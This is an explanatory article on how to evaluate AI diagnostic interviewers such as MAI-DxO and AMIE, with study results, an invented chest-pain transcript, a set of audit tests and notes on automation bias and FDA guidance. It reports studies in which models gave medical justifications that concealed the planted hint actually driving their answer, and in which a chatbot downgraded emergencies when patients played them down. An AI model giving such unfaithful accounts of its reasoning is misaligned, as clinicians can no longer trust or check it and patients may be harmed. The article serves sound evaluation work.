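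The doctors in the preprint averaged 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests in just under 12 minutes, and the best of the 21 reached 41% accuracy. The researchers had barred them from searching online because the original cases and their answers could be found there. That was a reasonable precaution, but it made the test unlike ordinary practice, and the later test with references is fairer.

### What the panel adds to the bare model

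Comparing MAI-DxO with its underlying language model used alone separates the effect of questioning from that of knowledge better than comparing it with doctors. The same model supplies the knowledge both times. Used alone, the model still chooses its own questions and tests, but with only a short, plain instruction.

GPT-5 alone was right in 78.9% of the 304 hard cases, and the panel was right in 83.2%, a difference of 13 cases. The panel also lowered the estimated cost per case from $8,409 to $5,430. So the panel mainly helped GPT-5 reach slightly more right answers with fewer or cheaper tests, and most of the panel's lead over doctors came from GPT-5 itself.

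*Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, gives results for other models. On the hard cases, the panel raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to almost 69%. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5, a newer model than GPT-5, from 72% to almost 87%, at a slightly lower cost.

The GPT-5.5 result is the most useful of these for judging the questioning. Alone, GPT-5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, but with the panel it scored higher. A lack of medical knowledge can't explain the lower score, since the panel draws on the same knowledge. GPT-5.5 presumably asked for the wrong evidence, stopped too soon or misjudged the evidence it had. The panel addresses all three problems at once, so the comparison can't show which one it corrected.

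In one case from the *Science* paper, a patient had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and ended with an explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to a past gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, proposed scurvy, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed it. Here the narrowing looks sound as well as successful, because scurvy explains findings that nerve damage doesn't, and the test could have ruled it out. One example chosen for a paper can't show how often this happens.

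On the emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference. GPT-5 did about as well alone as with the panel, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% both ways, at similar cost. Microsoft's researchers told TechCrunch that gains shrink as models approach the highest possible score. That could be right if some emergency records don't contain enough information to identify the diagnosis. Alternatively, any sensible line of questioning may have been enough for these cases. Either way, the 80% on emergency cases is weak evidence for the panel's method of asking questions, since the same model did about as well without it.

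The preprint's design includes two cut-down versions of MAI-DxO, one that diagnoses from the opening sentences alone and one that can ask questions but not order tests. The first version's score measures how much accuracy the system achieves without questions, through guesswork, memory or an obvious opening. Any accuracy the second version adds comes from questions. An accuracy figure for any interviewing program is more informative beside its no-questions score, which Wong and colleagues reported for MedClarify. According to the Korean report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), Microsoft will release SDBench's evaluation code and cost estimator to researchers, which should make it easier for others to run such checks.

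### Could the model have remembered the case?

Luck is unlikely to explain the results on the hard cases, because the program has to name the disease in its own words and many of the diseases are rare. Memorization is a more serious possibility, since the cases come from a famous journal. The journal charges for access, but Nori and colleagues accept that some models may have trained on the cases.

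The researchers held back the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, until they had finalized the system's design. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so accuracy should have dropped on them if the system had relied on memorized cases. It did about as well on the 56 as on the other 248, and the panel still outperformed the models used alone. This is good evidence that the 2025 scores did not come from memorization.

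The check weakens with each new model, though. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and its training data may include discussions of every case in the set. Its score of 72% without the panel is evidence that it had not memorised the whole set, since a model that knew the answers would not need the panel. But even partial memory could help. A model that vaguely associates Argentina and failing lungs with a particular infection may ask about it sooner, which would look like skilful questioning. A stronger check would be to alter the decisive findings so that a different disease becomes the right answer, as Chen and colleagues did with their paired cases.

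### Invented results and missing healthy patients

The Gatekeeper invents results to fill gaps in a case file. Even if none of these results leaks the diagnosis, they could distort the scores, because replies that are acceptable individually can still form a misleading pattern.

Suppose the file of a patient with acute coronary syndrome contains nothing about exertion, and the program asks question C. The Gatekeeper has the true diagnosis, and "yes" is a plausible answer, but on the made-up figures only half of such patients would say yes. If the Gatekeeper answered "yes" every time, the thorough program would recognise every case of acute coronary syndrome in the simulation but only half of them in a clinic. No single reply would look wrong, so finding the fault would require comparing how often the Gatekeeper invents a "yes" with how often real patients say yes, which is a separate check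 from looking for leaks.

The hard cases also include nobody who is healthy or has a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives, which are diagnoses of diseases the patient doesn't have. The omission also affects the questioning. Because every patient in the set has something remarkable, pursuing an unusual idea is always worthwhile, and a program never has to decide that the evidence points only to reflux. A program tuned on such cases might send many people with heartburn for scans.

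The emergency cases are closer to ordinary medicine but still differ from it. They come from a database of emergency room admissions, according to The Express Tribune, and people admitted to hospital are usually ill. Microsoft's next study should include a wider range of patients. Microsoft plans to work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to have consenting patients talk to MAI-DxO while they receive their usual emergency care, then compare its assessments with the doctors'. Real patients will answer the system's questions, so the study won't need a Gatekeeper to invent answers.

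### Accuracy when someone else asked the questions

A model can score well on real patients without asking any questions. Smithsonian Magazine described a study, published in *Science* in April 2026, in which a preview version of OpenAI's o1 diagnosed 76 emergency patients from the written notes in their hospital records. It did this at three stages of care, beginning with triage, and did better than practising doctors given the same notes. Nurses and doctors had already decided what to ask and what to write down, so the result is evidence that the model interprets a record well, but it doesn't show how the model would have gathered the information itself.

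Google's AMIE can be compared with doctors more directly, because both conducted their own interviews. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Tu and colleagues, AMIE and 20 primary care doctors consulted by text chat with actors, who did not know whether they were talking to AMIE or a doctor. AMIE's lists of possible conditions were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated its consultations higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated them higher on 25 of 26.

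The researchers then tested whether AMIE's better lists came from better questions. They gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' interviews, had it write a list from each, and compared these with the lists from its own interviews. The two sets were about equally accurate, and both were better than the doctors' lists. The doctors had evidently collected enough information for a better diagnosis than they gave. AMIE's advantage came from interpreting the answers, and its questions were about as productive as the doctors'.

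This experiment holds the interpreter constant and changes only the questions, so it can show the effect of the questioning in a way that a headline accuracy figure can't. However, an automatic judge scored the lists, and because the actors worked from prepared scenarios, they may have offered the important facts to any competent interviewer. If so, the two sets of questions would look equal because the cases were easy to question, as the emergency cases may have been for MAI-DxO. The doctors were also unused to the text chat, which may have slowed them down. When the researchers cut the transcripts short, accuracy levelled off within about ten turns, so the later questions seem to have added little to the diagnosis. They may still have helped to rule out a dangerous condition or reassure the patient.

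### AMIE with real patients

In October 2026, Beth Israel Deaconess and Google published a study of AMIE with real patients in *The Lancet*. According to 凤凰网, 98 people completed a text conversation with AMIE from home and then attended their clinic appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history while a doctor supervised live. The clinic doctor could read the transcript or a summary before the appointment.

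The feasibility study shows that patients with real complaints and no script will complete this kind of interview under supervision, which the study with actors could not show. But it had no control group, such as patients who answered a standard questionnaire or talked to a nurse, so it cannot show whether AMIE's questions helped the diagnosis.

The arrangement also makes agreement between AMIE and the clinic doctor hard to interpret, because a doctor who has read AMIE's interview starts the appointment with the facts AMIE asked about. If AMIE never asked the chest-pain patient about exertion, the doctor might not think to ask either, and both could settle on reflux partly because they relied on the same interview. Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO by comparing it with assessments that doctors make independently, which would avoid this problem.

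The results describe AMIE together with its live supervisor, so they can't establish how safely AMIE would question patients alone. Live supervision was still the right choice, because a supervisor who is ready to step in protects patients from a missed emergency.

### When the patient has to volunteer the facts

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a University of Oxford study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, separates a model's medical knowledge from its performance in conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever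 they normally would, such as a search engine.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

The 60-point difference in identifying conditions must have arisen in the conversation, because the models' medical knowledge was the same both times. Participants often left out important details, and the models sometimes misread what they said. Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Some information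 was also lost when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition and the participant left it out of the final answer.

Better questions would address only part of this. If a user types "bad chest pain after dinner, what is it?", a chatbot that asks about exertion, breathing and back pain can get the missing facts. One that answers immediately, as Handler and colleagues' five models usually did when nothing sounded urgent, will probably suggest reflux. But a chatbot that asks good questions can still fail the patient if its advice is hard to follow. The Oxford participants also worked from written scenarios and had no symptoms of their own. Someone in pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

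The three models in the trial are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what users leave unsaid. A higher written exam score would not show this improvement, because the older models already scored almost 95% when they had all the facts. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated ones, which did better than the real people and did not predict where real people would fail. SDBench's Gatekeeper is even easier to get information from than those simulated participants, because it answers every specific question fully and in clinical terms.

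## How a clinician can check a system

A published score is weak evidence of how a program will question a particular clinic's patients. A clinician can check this by collecting the program's records, reading some interviews turn by turn, and rerunning test cases with one detail changed. These steps don't require access to the program's code, but nobody has yet validated them as a single procedure. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no test of models' stated reasons that combines a grading scheme, free-text answers and a case that unfolds over time.

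### The records to ask for

For each interview, a reviewer needs a record of the full list of conditions with their scores after every turn, each question and answer, the reason the program stopped, and the software version.

Some systems keep working lists of conditions between turns, so a developer's objection that the program produces only a final list may not hold. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with real patients and extracted the conditions and probabilities from its working lists. They used another language model to do this, so a reviewer should compare a few of the extracted lists with the original text. The record should include every condition, because a display of the top three can hide a dangerous condition in fourth place.

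The interview record should show each answer both in the patient's words and in the form the program stored, so that a reviewer can tell whether the program recorded the answer wrongly or failed to use it. The record should also give the rule that ended the interview, such as a confidence threshold, a turn limit or an emergency flag, and not only a label like "Interview complete."

The version matters because a developer can replace the underlying language model without renaming the product. Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 interviews because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but a clinic that pooled interviews from before and after such a switch would be testing two systems as one. The clinic should repeat its checks after a change of model.

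### Reading one transcript

The log below is invented. It follows the chest-pain patient through three turns and gives the program's score for each condition, in percent.

| Turn | Question | Answer | Reflux | Acute coronary syndrome | Pulmonary embolism | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Through to the back? | "It goes through to my back" | 52 | 29 | 9 | 10 |
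| 2 | Worse on a deep breath? | "No" | 57 | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | Do large meals bring it on? | "Yes" | 64 | 25 | 3 | 8 |

At turn 1, the program also wrote "pain through to the back, compatible with reflux". It stopped after turn 3 because the leading condition had not changed for three turns, and it recommended an antacid and a routine appointment.

The reviewer should first cover the scores and note beside each answer which conditions it should make more or less likely. At turn 1, pancreatitis should rise sharply. With the made-up figures used throughout, it should reach 41%, above reflux at 34%, but in the log it stays at 10%. The program's note recorded the answer correctly, so the error is an ignored answer.

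Turn 2 is sound on its own, because applying Bayes' rule to the program's previous list gives almost exactly the scores in the log. A reviewer should therefore compare each list with the one before it, to find the turn that went wrong, and with the list that all the answers together justify, to find how far off the program is by the end.

The problem at turn 3 is the question, which mainly tests reflux. If it has the same made-up chances of a yes answer as the earlier reflux questions, its expected information gain is 0.035 bits, compared with 0.139 bits for a question about exertion, which the program never asked.

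After all three answers, a sound list would put reflux at 45%, pancreatitis at 34%, acute coronary syndrome at 19% and pulmonary embolism at 1%. Reflux also leads the program's list, so a reviewer who checked only the leading diagnosis would miss that the program puts pancreatitis at 8% instead of 34%.

The program also stopped for a poor reason. The leading condition stayed the same partly because the program ignored an answer, so the lack of change did not show that there was enough evidence. The advice is the most serious error, because acute coronary syndrome still has a 25% probability, far above the imaginary clinic's 2% threshold for emergency care.

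### Why the program's own reasons are not enough

The note at turn 1 includes the back pain, but the MedEinst test showed that a model can list a finding and still keep a first diagnosis that the finding counts against. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often the reasons a model gives affect its answer.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 medical exam questions and had them list the clinical facts behind each answer. The researchers then removed the cited facts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer, and only 19.2% did when the removed fact was a symptom, although symptoms are most of what an interview collects. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 10%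 of removals changed the answer.

These percentages probably overstate the problem. If three findings all point to pancreatitis, removing one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used all three. This could also explain why removals changed only 21% of correct answers but 40% of wrong ones in Bolla and colleagues' study. A correct answer often has more evidence behind it, so removing some of that evidence should be less likely to change the answer. The researchers instead suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

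Afolabi and colleagues' other main test avoids this difficulty. They added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. The other explanations gave medical reasons for an answer that the hint had probably caused.

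Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited medical questions by reversing a finding, its severity, or the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of these edits, the model's written reasoning did not reflect the change and its answer stayed the same. When a question about preventing acute mountain sickness was changed to the chronic form, one model's reasoning still discussed the acute form. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable. The fault was that the reasoning described the old question. Most of the models with readable reasoning were small, and the strongest current models may do better.

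A clinician can test whether an answer affects the list of conditions by changing it, as MedEinst does, while grading the program's written reasons shows only whether they are medically sensible. The test doesn't show how the program works internally, but a clinician deciding whether to trust a ranking mostly needs to know what changes it.

The program's reasons are still useful as predictions to test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes citing facts that support the current answer from naming a realistic change that would make a different answer more appropriate. A reviewer could ask the program that produced the log what change would have made it rank pancreatitis first. If it replies "pain going through to the back", that answer conflicts with the log.

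### Eight tests

For most of these tests, the clinician writes a case on a card and plays the patient through a test account. Before changing anything, the clinician should run the case at least five times, because many programs' answers vary from run to run. When Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times, average consistency ranged from 73% to 96% across models. If the list varies as much between identical runs as it does after a change, the clinician can't attribute the difference to the change.

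A changed answer may also lead the program to ask different questions afterwards, so the cleanest comparison uses the list immediately after the change, or a replay of the same transcript if the system accepts one. The clinician should write down the expected result beforehand, though a rough one, such as "pancreatitis should rise a lot", is enough.

The table uses the chest-pain case, and its percentages start from the opening list and the made-up figures.

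| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Change the answer about the back from yes to no | Pancreatitis is at about 41% after the yes and 5% after the no | The list is the same either way |
| Give the same answers in a different order | The final list is about the same | The leading condition or the advice changes |
| Repeat the yes in other words | Pancreatitis stays near 41% | Pancreatitis climbs towards 81% |
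| Answer "not sure" about the back | Pancreatitis stays near 10% | Pancreatitis falls to about 5%, as after a no |
| Mention exertion only if asked | The program asks, or sends the patient to emergency care | The program settles on reflux without asking |
| Add "my brother says it's just heartburn" | The list barely moves | Reflux jumps |
| Follow acute coronary syndrome through every turn | It stays under consideration until answers make it unlikely | It disappears with no answer against it |
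| Ask more questions after the program stops | No likely answer would change the advice | One ordinary answer would |

**Changing a decisive answer** can show whether the system ignored it. The clinician should look at the scores as well as the order, because other strong evidence can rightly keep the same condition in first place. Reversing an answer is different from deleting it. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) notes that removing "no chest pain" from a case makes the finding unavailable but does not assert that the patient has chest pain. Deleting the yes about the back should return pancreatitis to 10%, while changing it to a no should take pancreatitis to 5%.

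At least one of the reversed answers should be a denial. Liao and colleagues measured how combinations of findings affected the diagnoses of five small models, and five medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest effects. The reviewers accepted 111 as clinically valid, called 8 questionable and rejected 11. In all 11 rejected effects, an absent or excluding finding had raised the score of a diagnosis. For example, "no recent travel" raised the score for an asthma attack. Since the reviewers accepted most of the effects, a clinician should look for a medical explanation before counting a surprising change in score as a failure.

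**Reordering the answers** shows whether the program's list depends on which answers it received first. For a fair test, the clinician should compare the lists after the program has received every answer, because early stopping explained part of the effect that Feng and colleagues found. The order can also carry meaning, as when a patient says "it started after that", so the clinician should reorder only answers that make sense on their own.

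**Repeating an answer** in different words detects double counting. A small rise in a condition's probability can be justified if the program had some reason to doubt the answer the first time. The new wording must keep the same meaning, which is easy to get wrong. In one of Bolla and colleagues' examples, three rewordings of a case about a newborn should all have produced the same answer, but one did not. Where the original mentioned a small jaw and a cleft palate, that rewording, as printed, has only "distinct facial features", so the model may have changed its answer because it had lost information.

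**Answering "not sure"** shows whether a program records uncertainty as a no. The list should stay the same after this answer, so an unchanged list isn't a sign that it is stuck. A slight shift may be reasonable if patients with one condition are more often unsure than patients with other conditions. Ideally, the program asks the question again in simpler words.

A clinician can check for premature narrowing by **withholding a key fact**. The clinician plays a patient with acute coronary syndrome who describes a bad pain after dinner and mentions exertion only if asked. A program that advises calling an ambulance without asking about exertion has not failed, because the answer would not have changed the advice. If the clinician instead makes the fact impossible to obtain, the program should remain less certain.

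**Adding a misleading fact** shows whether the list changes too easily. The brother's opinion is nearly worthless as evidence, but a real finding that points the wrong way, such as some relief from an antacid, should raise the probability of reflux a little, and later answers should be able to lower it again. Some statements sound like opinions but contain evidence. "It feels exactly like the reflux I had last year" should also make reflux more likely. The clinician should also play a patient who insists that it is probably nothing. Chouayfati and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergencies and changed its recommendations when patients played down their symptoms.

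A clinician can **follow a dangerous condition** through any real transcript, because this check requires no change to the input. In the log, acute coronary syndrome starts at 30% and moves to 29%, 30% and 25%, and no answer comes close to ruling it out. Noting beside each question which conditions it could tell apart shows that no question tested for a heart condition. A fall in the score is not always a fault, because a justified rise in another condition also lowers it. A condition may also be missing only because the display is shortened, which the clinician can check in the full record.

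**Asking more questions** shows whether a program stopped too early. The clinician should choose the extra questions, because programs that have to continue often ask poor ones. Going by the final list in the log, about one patient in five would say that exertion brings on the pain, and that answer would put acute coronary syndrome first at 63%, so the program stopped too early. A rare answer that overturns a well-supported list doesn't show that a program stopped too early, because a sufficiently unusual answer could change almost any diagnosis. A later blood test doesn't show it either, because no question could have revealed the result.

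### How many cases, and which ones

A program that passes every test may still fail often. If it truly failed in 5% of cases, it would get through 60 cases without a failure about one time in twenty (0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times is 0.046). Sixty clean cases therefore leave a failure rate of up to about 5% possible, at the usual 95% confidence level. The general formula is:

Highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

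Here n is the number of cases, none of which had a failure. When n is more than about 30, the result is close to 3 divided by n.

| Cases without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

One failure in 60 cases raises the limit to nearly 8%. The cases also have to be separate patients. Sixty rewordings of the chest-pain case are good for finding a particular fault, but they count as one patient. If only six of the 60 patients have acute coronary syndrome, the failure rate for that condition could be as high as 39% even with no failures in the test.

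In the AMIE study, doctors supervised 100 completed interviews and never had to stop one, but the true rate of interviews that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. The language model changed halfway through, so the rate for each version could be nearly 6%. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The supervisor spoke to the patient three times: once to clarify symptoms that might have meant an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. Counting all three as failures gives a rate of 3%, and the true rate could be higher, so a clinic should define failure before it starts testing.

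The limits apply only to patients like those in the test. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, 51% of participants were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits. Participants needed a computer and had English as their primary language, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Triage staff had already decided that none of the participants needed emergency care. The absence of safety stops is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe for an older patient who has had severe chest pain for an hour.

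Published benchmarks have a different bias. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their cases, taken from medical journals, don't reflect the mix of diseases in ordinary care. A clinic can better estimate a system's failure rate by testing it on consecutive cases from its own records, including patients who are hard to interview. The sample will contain few emergencies, so the clinic should add a set of dangerous cases and report its failure rate separately, because a combined rate would not apply to any real group of patients.

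### Reviewers who defer to the system

The procedure depends on a clinician noticing mistakes, but clinicians often go along with a computer's wrong advice, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience did not fully protect these readers, though the drop may differ in practice because the suggestions were simulated and the errors unusually frequent.

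Results are similar for diagnosis without images. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. Their confidence was unrelated to whether the aid was right.

Training in the use of AI does not fully protect clinicians from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for some of the physicians, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT. According to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning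 Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the participants came from several medical institutions in Pakistan.

Warnings seem to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another randomized trial, 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations for six cases, with deliberate errors in three. One group also received ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numeric rating and a traffic-light colour based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial can't show which part of the warning helped, and the benefit would probably be smaller where all the models make the same mistake.

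Explanations are a less reliable safeguard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, which is a practical reason to insist on a record that a reviewer can read quickly.

For this reason, a reviewer should write down their own list before looking at the program's scores, as in the reading of the log above. The clinic can also mix in some transcripts with known errors, such as an altered score after a decisive answer, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss half of these, finding no errors in the real transcripts is weak evidence that there are none. None of these trials tested either precaution, but both take little effort.

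Reviewers also need time. In 16 of 60 survey responses in the AMIE study, clinic doctors said they had no chance to review the interview before the appointment. A clinic should not assume that a doctor has checked a transcript just because it was sent to them.

### What the FDA guidance asks for

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which software is excluded. The FDA published it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

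Software has to meet four criteria to qualify. The fourth is that it must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they rely on their own judgement and not primarily on the software. To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- identify the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good it must be
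- describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the results apply to their own patients
- show relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted data

The last recommendation would help with the chest-pain log, since a clinician could see that the program had no information about exertion. The guidance also advises showing how the software applied its logic to the patient. A language model's written reasons may not do this even if they appear to, since the experiments above show that they can leave out what changed the answer. The four recommendations don't include a list after every turn or a reason for stopping, so a clinic has to request those itself.

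Much of this software can't use the exemption. Software that makes recommendations to patients, such as a symptom checker used at home, counts as a device. The FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that uses electrocardiogram reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. A program that assesses a patient who has had severe chest pain for an hour would probably fail the criterion too.

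A program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to give a clinician a list of possible conditions may stay outside the FDA's active oversight. So may a program that presents a single diagnosis, if the alternatives are "highly improbable" and the clinician reviews the output. But the alternatives may look improbable only because the program ignored an answer, as it did with pancreatitis in the log, and a clinician who sees only the final diagnosis cannot tell.
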